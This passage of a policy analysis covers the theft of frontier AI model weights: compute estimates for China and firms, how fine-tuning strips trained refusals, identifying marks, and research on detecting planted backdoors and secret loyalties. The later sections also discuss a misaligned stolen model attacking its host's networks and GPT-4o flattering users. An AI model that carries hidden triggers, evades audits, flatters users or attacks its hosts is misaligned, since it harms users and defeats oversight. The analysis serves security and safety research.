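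However, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites research that found that models below a critical size fail to learn rare and complex tasks, even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity. The thief may have wanted a frontier model for exactly those rare tasks.

### Giving a weaker model more time

Instead of stealing a stronger model, a state with plenty of chips could run its own weaker model for longer on each task. If this worked for every task, compute would fully substitute for stolen weights.

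In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a rule of thumb that ten times as much computing per task counts for about as much as five times the pre-training. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he gives a range of 3 to 10 times and adds that the gains often level off once computing per task has grown by a few factors of ten.

Ruiloba Portilla tested the trade-off between training and inference compute on newer data in August 2026. Models trained with about a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens, instead of 111,300, to reach the same score on GPQA-Diamond. The analysis estimates that a tenfold cut in training compute requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), although these two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The increase in chips needed may be smaller still, because models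 with less training tend to be smaller and need less compute per token.

If the range is 14 to 25, a state that matched the stolen model in this way could do as much work as 16,000 to 29,000 copies of it, compared with the 400,000 copies it could run after a theft. The total is the same whether the state runs fewer copies or runs the same number more slowly.

According to Ord, the trade works best where answers can be checked objectively, as in much of mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. Gundlach and colleagues' results qualify this slightly. About half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond coincided with higher spending per run, but the share was much smaller for competition mathematics and software repair. They suggest that reinforcement learning made models better at mathematics and software repair without directly making them more expensive to run. More thinking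 time may well help with both, but much of the recent improvement seems to be in the weights, which a thief can take.

On other tasks the weaker model never catches up. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and trained the larger one with about nine times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token, so giving both models more tokens widened the gap. The smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, possibly because the problems were easy enough for it.

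Gains from using more tokens levelled off in every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined. Newer models level off at higher scores, and on most tests they can use more tokens before they do. Forethought reports that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and that its score was still rising. But o3 was also better trained, so the extra compute doesn't account for all of the improvement. Running o3 on the puzzles cost about $3,000 a task.

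Ord concludes that weights become less worth stealing if developers stop improving the underlying models and get their gains from a hundred times more computing per task, because the thief still has to pay for the computing. This is a good argument about the gang, which would go from 500 copies to five, but it is weaker for the state, which would have 4,000 and already owns the chips. Its premise also looks doubtful given Ruiloba Portilla's data, in which models with more training did better at any given number of tokens. Ord makes an exception for thieves who need only a few hard answers, such as information for a chemical or biological weapon, for which five copies might be enough.

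### How far the distinction holds

Stealing weights does not change C, but it can increase what the thief gets from each chip, sometimes by a lot. A thief that had planned to train its own model can cancel the run, which adds perhaps 10% to 23% to the number of copies it can run. A year's advantage in efficiency could triple the number of copies, while a large flagship model could cut it by two thirds. Using the stolen model to teach smaller ones might bring a several-fold gain, but nobody has measured it. On work where extra thinking time can replace better training, a state whose own model had a tenth of the victim's training compute would need 14 to 25 times as many chips to get the same results without the theft. Where extra thinking time stops helping, adding chips would not close the gap.

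These gains multiply the output of the chips a thief already has. If the theft made each of the gang's chips 25 times as productive, the gang would have the equivalent of 12,500 H100e, about 3% of what the state had before its own theft. If the state gained by the same factor, it would still have 800 times as much effective compute as the gang.

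## How many copies a state or large firm could run

The state with 400,000 H100e was a hypothetical chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. China is the best-studied real case, and it probably had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is a tenth of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide by then, the same share as the state to which the marginal replicator argument did not apply. If the Chinese government had given 30% of those chips to one stolen frontier model, it could have run around a million copies on long, demanding tasks. The number of chips is uncertain, and the number of copies per chip is much more so.

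### Why one estimate gives China 5% and another 10%

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's stock of AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025.

The 10% comes from customs records, to which Epoch AI adds the chips China makes itself. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the data, that trade records can show where advanced AI chips go because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in manufacturing.

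The 5% is based on each chipmaker's sales, which Epoch AI divided among the buyers using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. For China, Epoch AI counted chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but not smuggled chips or the output of smaller Chinese chipmakers.

Adding the missing chips closes the gap. The first three rows below come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Its count relies partly on Epoch AI's data. The smuggling figure comes directly from Epoch AI.

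| Chips in China, roughly to the end of 2025 | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 2.3% |
| Huawei | 700,000 | 3.5% |
| Other Chinese chipmakers | 200,000 | 1.0% |
| Smuggled (median estimate) | 660,000 | 3.3% |
| Total | 2.0 million | 10% |

The first two rows add up to a little under 6%, close to the ownership estimate. The match is partly coincidence, because the customs figure also covers some of 2026 and no row is exact. Epoch AI (2026) added smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April, a few weeks after it published the 5% figure.

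China's share looks larger by chip count, at about 18% according to 何, but many of those chips are weak ones such as the H20.

### Estimating the smuggled third

Smuggled chips make up about a third of the AI compute in China, and they are the hardest part to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

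Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China both from the chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and from those reaching Chinese buyers. For the first estimate, it added up cases from indictments and press investigations. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Another concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, though Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The cases total nearly 300,000 H100e. After Epoch AI allowed for false accusations and undetected smuggling, its median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

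At the buyers' end, it multiplied the number of dealers that journalists had found by a plausible yearly volume for each, from about 200 to 12,000 chips, which gave 700,000 chips. The final estimate combines the two estimates, with more weight on the one from the indictments.

The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators catch. Epoch AI's figure for this share is an educated guess, with a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade records give the estimate some independent support. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. If the missing $3 billion bought as much compute per dollar as the Supermicro servers, it would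 account for about 170,000 H100e through Malaysia alone, or a quarter of the median estimate.

If the other rows of the table stay fixed, the smuggling range puts China's total between 1.7 million and 3 million H100e. ChinaTalk's lower median for smuggling, 452,000, would make the total 1.8 million. But ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on an earlier CNAS model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates.

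### A country with about as much compute as one company

At the same date, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e. Epoch AI estimated this from OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives a similar figure. Anthropic probably had a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

China as a whole therefore had only slightly more AI compute than OpenAI, and perhaps no more. OpenAI's figure covers data centres already in operation, whereas China's includes chips that may not yet have been installed. If new chips take three months to install, about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. At the same proportion, China would have had 1.6 million running. Some older chips will also have burnt out, and Nvidia doesn't service smuggled ones.

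OpenAI also decides what its chips do, while China's chips belong to many competing companies that use them for their own models, cloud customers and advertising. To run one stolen model on a large share of the country's chips, the government would first have to take chips from these companies or persuade them to cooperate. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and considers the objection that China might pool its chips when the United States could not. Pooling could help China a lot against a single American developer, but would help much less if the American companies also worked together.

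### Giving 10%, 30% or 60% to one model

According to Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, each copy needs about 0.56 H100 equivalents (H100e) for 128,000-token inputs and about 0.014 H100e for 8,000-token inputs.

| Share of China's 2 million H100e | H100e | Copies on long inputs | Copies on short inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200,000 | 360,000 | 14 million |
| 30% | 600,000 | 1.1 million | 43 million |
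| 60% | 1.2 million | 2.1 million | 86 million |

The first column of copies is the better guide to work that would justify stealing a frontier model. Its middle figure varies from 900,000 to 1.6 million across the smuggling range alone. If the stolen model used three times as much computing per token as Kimi K2.6, every entry would fall to a third. China's chips are also older on average than the ones Epoch AI modelled.

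OpenAI could run 1.5 million copies of the same model on half of its compute. China would need 43% of its compute to run as many.

How much Chinese firms would lose depends on what they were using those chips for before. Nobody has published a breakdown for China. If Chinese firms divide their compute as OpenAI did, half goes to serving and half to research and training, or a million H100e each.

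At 10%, the stolen model would take a fifth of the serving capacity, which a government could probably get from a few large companies without much disruption. At 30%, it would take three fifths. If the stolen model replaced weaker Chinese models, customers would lose little and might get better service. If the state kept it for hacking, weapons research and its own ministries, Chinese companies would have to turn away more than half of their AI business.

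Secrecy makes the second outcome more likely. A state hiding the theft would have to keep the model away from most customers, in case the developer recognised it. Each secret copy would then run on a chip that would otherwise earn money.

At 60%, the model would use all the serving capacity and a fifth of the capacity for research. That leaves 800,000 H100e for all Chinese developers' experiments and training runs combined, less than half of what OpenAI alone had. The remainder could be even smaller, since some of the stock must be running recommendation systems for shopping and video apps. Outside analysts think such systems took about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025. A government might accept this in a war or for a few months, but making it permanent would cripple the country's AI industry.

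### Memory

H100e undervalues the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has plenty of fast memory. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025, and these count as only 224,000 H100e. But sixteen H20s can hold a one-terabyte model with half a terabyte left for conversations, so all the H20s together could make up about 93,000 such installations, each handling many conversations at once. The table may therefore understate the number of copies, at least for work where the model writes a lot.

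A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's newer chips. Fast AI chips need HBM, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but only about 240,000 with Chinese HBM. Roughly 500,000 will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The remaining 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory.

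Each of those 750,000 chips reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, about half the rate of an H100. Huawei sells them for prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than writing the answer. An operator could use these chips to process long documents and then use H20s or other chips with faster memory to write the answers, although splitting the work this way takes good software and a fast connection between the machines.

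Huawei's production in 2026 totals 880,000 H100e, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's production, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's error range. It would still add more than 40% to the stock China had at the end of 2025.

### Moving a model to other chips

A little over half of the compute in the first table, about 1.1 million H100e, is in Nvidia chips, counting smuggled ones. If the stolen model ran on Nvidia hardware, the thief could run the 10% and 30% cases entirely on Nvidia chips, whose software is mature and familiar, and would need Huawei chips only for the 60% case. A model that its developer runs on other chips would be harder to run. Most of Google's compute is in its own TPUs, which China doesn't have in any quantity, so the code for running a stolen Gemini might have to be rewritten even for Nvidia chips.

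Moving a model to Ascend chips is harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with help from Huawei's engineers, but according to Epoch AI it could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Serving models on Ascend seems to go better. Cunningham reports in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that DeepSeek described V4, released as a preview in April 2026, as optimised for Ascend, and that Huawei announced support for it on its newest systems.

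DeepSeek, however, could design V4 for those chips and ask its own staff about anything that went wrong, whereas a thief has to adapt someone else's design, possibly without documentation. This could make the model much slower, since Epoch AI notes that the choice of serving software can change performance more than tenfold on identical hardware. Engineers would probably narrow the gap over weeks or months, but until then the thief would run far fewer copies than the table shows.

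Huawei's large systems may help run very big models. One existing product joins 384 chips in a single fast network, and the company plans to ship another with 8,192 this year. Many recent models consist of separate parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips leaves each chip with little to hold or run, which partly makes up for its weakness. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well the largest systems work.

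### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of a large Chinese site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows its construction on satellite images, which show when cooling fans start turning and cars appear outside a building. It estimates the site's computing capacity from its cooling capacity and company statements about the chips. By this estimate, the site had 19,000 H100 equivalents in the summer of 2025 and 81,000 by August 2026, and Epoch AI projects 141,000 for early 2028. Epoch AI puts the site at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

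At 0.56 H100e per copy, Horinger could run about 145,000 copies today. The 10% case would require two and a half sites of that size, and the 30% case more than seven. Using several sites to serve the model is mostly an administrative nuisance, but a state that spread the weights over dozens of sites would have to keep the theft secret among many more operators. The small size of Chinese sites would matter more for a large training run.

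### Chips rented abroad

These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s (about 37,000 H100e) through a Japanese cloud company. It expects Chinese customers to use much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia, on contracts of five to seven years. Such deals were legal under American law in May 2026.

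Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much US compute China rents. ChinaTalk's simulation gives a median of about a million H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million, and ChinaTalk calls this the most uncertain part of its whole count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a lower limit of 670,000 H100e and an upper limit of about 9 million. The upper limit rules out very little, since it is close to half of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

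Including rented chips raises ChinaTalk's total to 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, reached the same figure by estimating how much compute China's AI companies would need for the work they do. Its author admits to a good deal of guesswork, so the agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence.

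A thief would be foolish to put stolen American weights on a server in Malaysia or Japan, where the provider might find them or cut off access. But Chinese firms could move ordinary work to rented chips abroad, leaving more chips at home for the stolen model. If they could shift 600,000 H100e of work this way, they could run the 30% case and give up almost none of their other work.

Such a swap would require firms to have spare capacity abroad, and Chinese rules may stop them from sending some customer data out of the country. ChinaTalk also doubts that they can use the foreign chips for large-scale training, because of long-distance communication delays. But Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, so distance can't prevent it entirely.

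### More chips but a smaller share

China's stock is growing more slowly than the world's. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute in the chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Since the world's total tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, buyers must have acquired about 13 million that year. If they bought 2.5 times as much in 2026, the total would reach 53 million by the end of the year.

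China would have to add 3.3 million H100e in 2026 to keep a tenth of that. Huawei's production and smuggling at the 2025 rate would provide about 1.4 million. Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026), citing Reuters, describes another 600,000 Nvidia H200s stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Even with all of those and some additional chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers, China's share would drop to about 8%. The decline could be slower, since the customs-based 10% figure already covers part of 2026, but 何 reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of the year.

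The comparison with OpenAI has probably changed as well. Epoch AI expected the company's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026, to nearly 7 million H100e, while the additions above would give China a little over 4 million. If China gave 30% of its compute to a stolen model, it could run more than 2 million copies on long inputs, twice as many as a year before, but its total compute could still be further behind that of the company it stole from.

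Epoch AI's forecasts also put Huawei far behind Nvidia through 2028. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about a million H100e that year, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied would raise that share to 11%, but it would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers it implausible. The gap in memory bandwidth is slightly smaller. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's chips would provide 1.4% as much bandwidth as Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

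The trend might reverse by 2030. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Nvidia will presumably make more by 2030, so Huawei's share of that year's market would be lower.

Political decisions could change the forecast faster than chip production can. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Together with Huawei's production, those chips would have kept China's share of the world total at about a tenth.

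### American companies and other states

Companies hold the largest stocks of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of around 5 million H100 chips, two and a half times as much as China, and Meta had 2.3 million, slightly more than China. A tenth of Google's chips could run about 890,000 copies of a stolen model on long inputs.

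These companies also need their chips for other work. About half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, and the rest supports its own models, search and advertising. Google already has a frontier model, so each stolen copy would improve little on what it could run legally. A company with a similar stock of chips and a weaker model would gain more. Microsoft and Amazon can get much of the benefit by contract, since they already sell access to OpenAI's models that run in their own data centres. Most of the engineering is already done there, so the main barriers to unrestricted use are the contract, the law and whatever protection OpenAI has placed around the weights.

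Most states have far less compute. The United States accounts for 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China for 10%, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. Epoch AI says Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, have only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters. Much of the hardware in a country may also belong to American cloud companies or be rented to foreign customers. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what it calls sovereign AI projects, which governments support in their national interest, but Epoch AI says companies seem to own most of those chips too.

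A government that could direct 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 would have 200,000 H100e. If it used 30% of this for a stolen model, it could run about 107,000 copies on long inputs. Google could run as many with 1.2% of its chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, could do so with 8% of its compute, assuming its 850 megawatts of active data centres had OpenAI's ratio of compute to power and so provided about 760,000 H100e. The government would still have enough copies for a large intelligence or weapons programme, and unlike either company it could protect the people running them from prosecution.

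## Retraining a stolen model and trusting it

An unmodified frontier model would refuse some of the work that an intelligence or weapons programme wants done, because developers train their models to turn down requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers also place further controls around the models. A state with a large compute base can get past nearly all of these safeguards, but it will find it much harder to be sure that nothing else is hidden in the model.

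### Safeguards that stay with the developer

A thief who copies a closed model's weights doesn't get the safeguards the developer runs outside the model: customer checks, monitoring, usage rules, account bans and filters that screen requests and answers for harmful content. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Moonshot's model with closed American ones. The two institutes, which test AI models for the British and American governments, ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, as they would be for a thief.

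The developer also can't correct a stolen copy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). OpenAI could not have withdrawn a flawed version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

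A stolen closed model may be worse than an open one in one respect. Bengio and colleagues warn that it would pose similar risks, but potentially without any of the mitigations. A developer that plans to publish its weights can prepare for tampering, while one that plans to keep them private may rely on its filters and leave more dangerous knowledge in the model.

### Safeguards that travel with the file

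A stolen model keeps its trained refusals and its broader dispositions, such as honesty, but fine-tuning can weaken both. Nobody has published tests on a stolen frontier model, so the evidence comes from open-weight models.

Removing a model's refusals can be very cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for less than $200 of compute.

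Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Other researchers had hardened five of the models. For each model and kind of tampering, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. They graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model, hardened or not, scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

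Those models had at most 8 billion weights, while a frontier model has a trillion or more. Greater size doesn't seem to make safeguards harder to remove, though. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that removing them took little computing at every size tested. It also exposed more dangerous ability in larger models, because they had more to begin with.

OpenAI has run the closest public approximation to a well-funded thief retraining a stolen model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss-120b before its release, using the company's own best training methods and assuming an adversary with a compute budget in the millions of dollars. The model's refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.

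Developers can make a more durable safeguard by removing dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues find that it works best for whole fields of science and poorly for habits such as refusing. They leave open whether it can remove offensive hacking skills without also removing defensive ones, since the two overlap. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attempt in which Moonshot removed cyberattack material before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model's other training apparently added far more hacking skill than the filtering removed.

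Safeguards that take ten times more fine-tuning to remove could stop a criminal group, but a state can easily do that much. A state also has its own scientists and archives, so it can restore material missing from the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defences can therefore only make this harder.

### What a large compute base adds

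Removing refusals only gives access to abilities the model already has. Adding new ones takes more work, and Wallace and colleagues had mixed success. Their model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. It hardly improved at hacking, even after training on 264 hacking puzzles. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and it never broke into a simulated network without hints. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on nearly every test.

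The researchers blame much of this on general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. A thief in late 2026 would start from a far more capable model. The researchers also had little training data and no examples of real zero-days, which are software flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. An intelligence service may have a private stock of zero-days, as well as records of its past operations and replicas of foreign networks.

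A state also has much more compute than the hypothetical adversary with $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that budget buys 2.5 million chip-hours. A tenth of China's compute at the end of 2025, or 200,000 H100e, provides that in half a day. In a month, the state could do nearly sixty runs of that size, or use all the compute for one long run of reinforcement learning.

Moonshot's releases suggest that a long run of further training can improve a model. On its Kimi blog, the company describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more compute spent on training after the main stage, across hundreds of kinds of task, and reports gains in all of them. K3.1 Pro appeared about three months after K3 and scored about 61% on Moonshot's hardest in-house coding test, up from about 56%.

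Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can grade. Hacking suits it well, because a program can check whether an intrusion worked. For surveillance, a police force could use closed cases and reward the model for linking an anonymous account to the person investigators have already identified. Weapons design is harder, because simulators can grade only some of the work and physical tests take time, however many chips the state has.

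A model can also solve more problems without retraining if it gets more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that their model would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking puzzle to solve three quarters of them. They think a well-resourced actor could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but that so many failures would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network.

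The state can keep many specialised versions of the model. A hundred full versions, at sixteen H100s each, would occupy 1,600, less than 1% of the 200,000. The state can also connect them to intercepted messages, tax files and camera footage inside its own closed networks. No intelligence service would willingly send such files to an American company's servers, so stealing the model allows work that a paid account would not.

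The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* states that the Chinese military already uses American open models and argues that it would probably use stolen ones too. It predicts that they would help Chinese hackers find zero-days and write malware that evades detection. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3, an open model, helped with offensive hacking without objection in the British and American test, but did much worse than the leading American models. A state that downloads K3 therefore has few refusals to remove, but gets a model less capable at hacking than a stolen leading one. Wallace and colleagues' fine-tuning did not reach o3's performance, which also suggests that fine-tuning is a poor substitute for a better starting model.

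### What the thief still lacks

According to Banerjee, weights reveal little beyond a model's architecture, although a thief who can get them has probably taken other secrets too. To train K3.1 Pro, Moonshot had to improve its reinforcement-learning software, the isolated environments for practice runs, the scheduling of those runs and the checks on whether tasks are sound. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the company published some of its tools with K3's weights, including software for running agents at scale, whereas a thief would have to steal such tools as well as the weights.

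China could make up for most of this with help from firms like Moonshot, which already have their own tools. A government with plenty of chips but no strong AI company would have a harder time, and might use the stolen model for years with few changes.

The developer's records are harder to replace. They show what data went into the model, what went wrong during training, how the model behaved in tests and which problems the staff never solved. Without them, the thief has to work out from the weights alone whether the model is safe to rely on.

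### Marks that identify the model

A developer may have marked its model in order to recognise copies. Researchers have proposed subtler marks than Banerjee's secret phrase. *ForgetMark* (2026) describes a mark that makes the model forget selected things in a recognisable pattern. The method identified marked models every time and still worked after moderate fine-tuning. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) instead uses patterns that arise naturally in the weights during training, and argues that they are hard to erase with further training.

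These results are weak evidence about what a thief with time and chips could do. Months of reinforcement learning go well beyond moderate fine-tuning, and *EverTracer* (2025), which proposes another mark, acknowledges that nobody has systematically studied deliberate attempts to erase such marks. A thief may not even need to erase the mark, because it doesn't stop the model from working and the developer can't test a model that stays inside a state's closed networks.

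### Could the thief find a planted behaviour?

A planted behaviour could do more damage. The developer might have trained the model to act normally until some condition is met and then, for instance, write subtly faulty code. Researchers call this a backdoor if a fixed trigger sets it off. It is not publicly known whether any frontier developer has planted one, so the thief can't rule it out. Developers do have a good reason not to, because a backdoor might go off for paying customers. In one experiment in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), a backdoor misfired on up to 21% of ordinary inputs early in training and still on 1% after much more training.

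In their main experiment, Lamerton and Roger trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights to serve a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise they behaved normally. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. The researchers then tried to detect it by questioning the models in five ways, and succeeded only when they already knew whom the model served. Even then, no method worked more than 17% of the time.

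Inspecting the training data worked better. Another model scored samples of the data by how alarming they were. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven highest-scoring samples were planted. When a thirty-second was planted, one of the three highest-scoring samples was. These counts are tiny, and the thief can't use the method because the data stayed with the developer.

A thief with many chips can search by brute force instead. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible beneficiary with every plausible triggering condition, but consider it too expensive for even a moderately long list, though it might not be for a state. Testing a thousand beneficiaries with a thousand conditions, at 20 automated audits per pair, would take 20 million audits, or 20 per copy if the state ran a million copies.

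The search could still fail, because the list might not contain the right pair or the right pair might fail to trigger the behaviour. When Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted examples into a much larger amount of ordinary data, 20 audits of each of three models with the correct politician and condition triggered the behaviour zero, three and zero times. Such audits can also give false alarms, and one model without any planted loyalty looked loyal in 70% of them. The researchers could compare their models with clean versions, which a thief would not have.

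Having the weights also lets the thief examine the model's internal activity. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model trained to conceal the user's gender denied knowing it, while its internal activity pointed strongly to "female". However, the auditors had hints about the kind of secret to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated investigator on 56 models with planted behaviours. The investigator did best with tools that gave the model many varied prompts, although tools for examining internal activity sometimes helped. The behaviours were harder to identify in models trained more heavily not to admit them.

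People checking a stolen model may also miss a backdoor because they search for the wrong kind of signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a harmless backdoor that makes an 8-billion-weight model switch from English to French when it reads a short Latin phrase. Between the trigger and the switch, the signal ran separately from the model's normal representation of language, so a search for language-like signals would have missed it.

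Two recent methods are more encouraging for the thief. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a model that turned hostile in response to a particular word. The method found several phrases closely related to that word without setting off the behaviour, which would give an analyst a good lead. According to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), light fine-tuning on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviours even if the tester doesn't know the trigger. So far this has worked in controlled settings, and its inventors have not yet compared it with other methods.

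A thief will want to fine-tune the model anyway, but *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself triggers a backdoor. Such a model could pass every test on arrival and then behave differently after fine-tuning. The thief would have to test it again after every round of training, and test each specialised version separately.

A well-resourced thief would probably catch a crude backdoor but could easily miss a narrow one. The experiments mostly involve small models, and frontier models may be harder to search, though a state could put far more effort into searching than any of these teams did. No test can prove that a model has no backdoor, so a careful state would prefer to use the model for work it can check. For example, it can confirm that a software flaw the model finds is real before exploiting it. It would be less willing to let the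 model write code for its own military networks, where a mistake might stay hidden for years.

### Flaws the developer never found

A stolen model may have some dangerous behaviour that no one planted. Bengio and colleagues note that people who build on open-weight models inherit the models' flaws, including weaknesses to deliberately misleading inputs. A thief inherits these flaws too, and doesn't get the developer's later fixes.

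The developer also still has an identical copy of the model. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers may be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The developer or its government could likewise search its own copy for inputs that make the model fail, then place them in documents the thief's copies are likely to process. Heavy retraining might remove some of these weaknesses, but the thief wouldn't know which ones.

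### A stolen model with goals of its own

Now suppose the model is misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals its developer didn't intend, and that these goals are harmful. Little research deals directly with the theft of such a model, so most of the argument is inference from related cases.

Banerjee lists the model itself as a possible thief, but a model that escaped on its own would have to find chips to run on. A state that stole it might supply enough chips to run a million copies and would protect the data centres.

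The thief would also know less about the model than its developer, without the developer's monitoring or records of earlier misbehaviour. *AI Security Priorities* ranks research on AI systems that attack the infrastructure hosting them among the most cost-effective work in the field. A stolen model could attack the thief's networks in the same way, and those networks may also hold the thief's intelligence files.

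Retraining might replace the harmful goals, but the thief would have to judge from the model's behaviour whether it had worked. Retraining might also make the problem worse. Lamerton and Roger cite a 2026 *Nature* paper in which Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model broadly misaligned. A military thief would want to train the model on hacking, but it is unknown whether months of such training would have this effect.

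If the model is misaligned, copies with the same goals could be running on both sides until the developer discovers the problem. The developer can then withdraw its own copies and warn the thief, but the thief may suspect a trick. The argument that well-behaved AI would outcompete the rest is weak in this case, because the majority's AI would be misaligned too.

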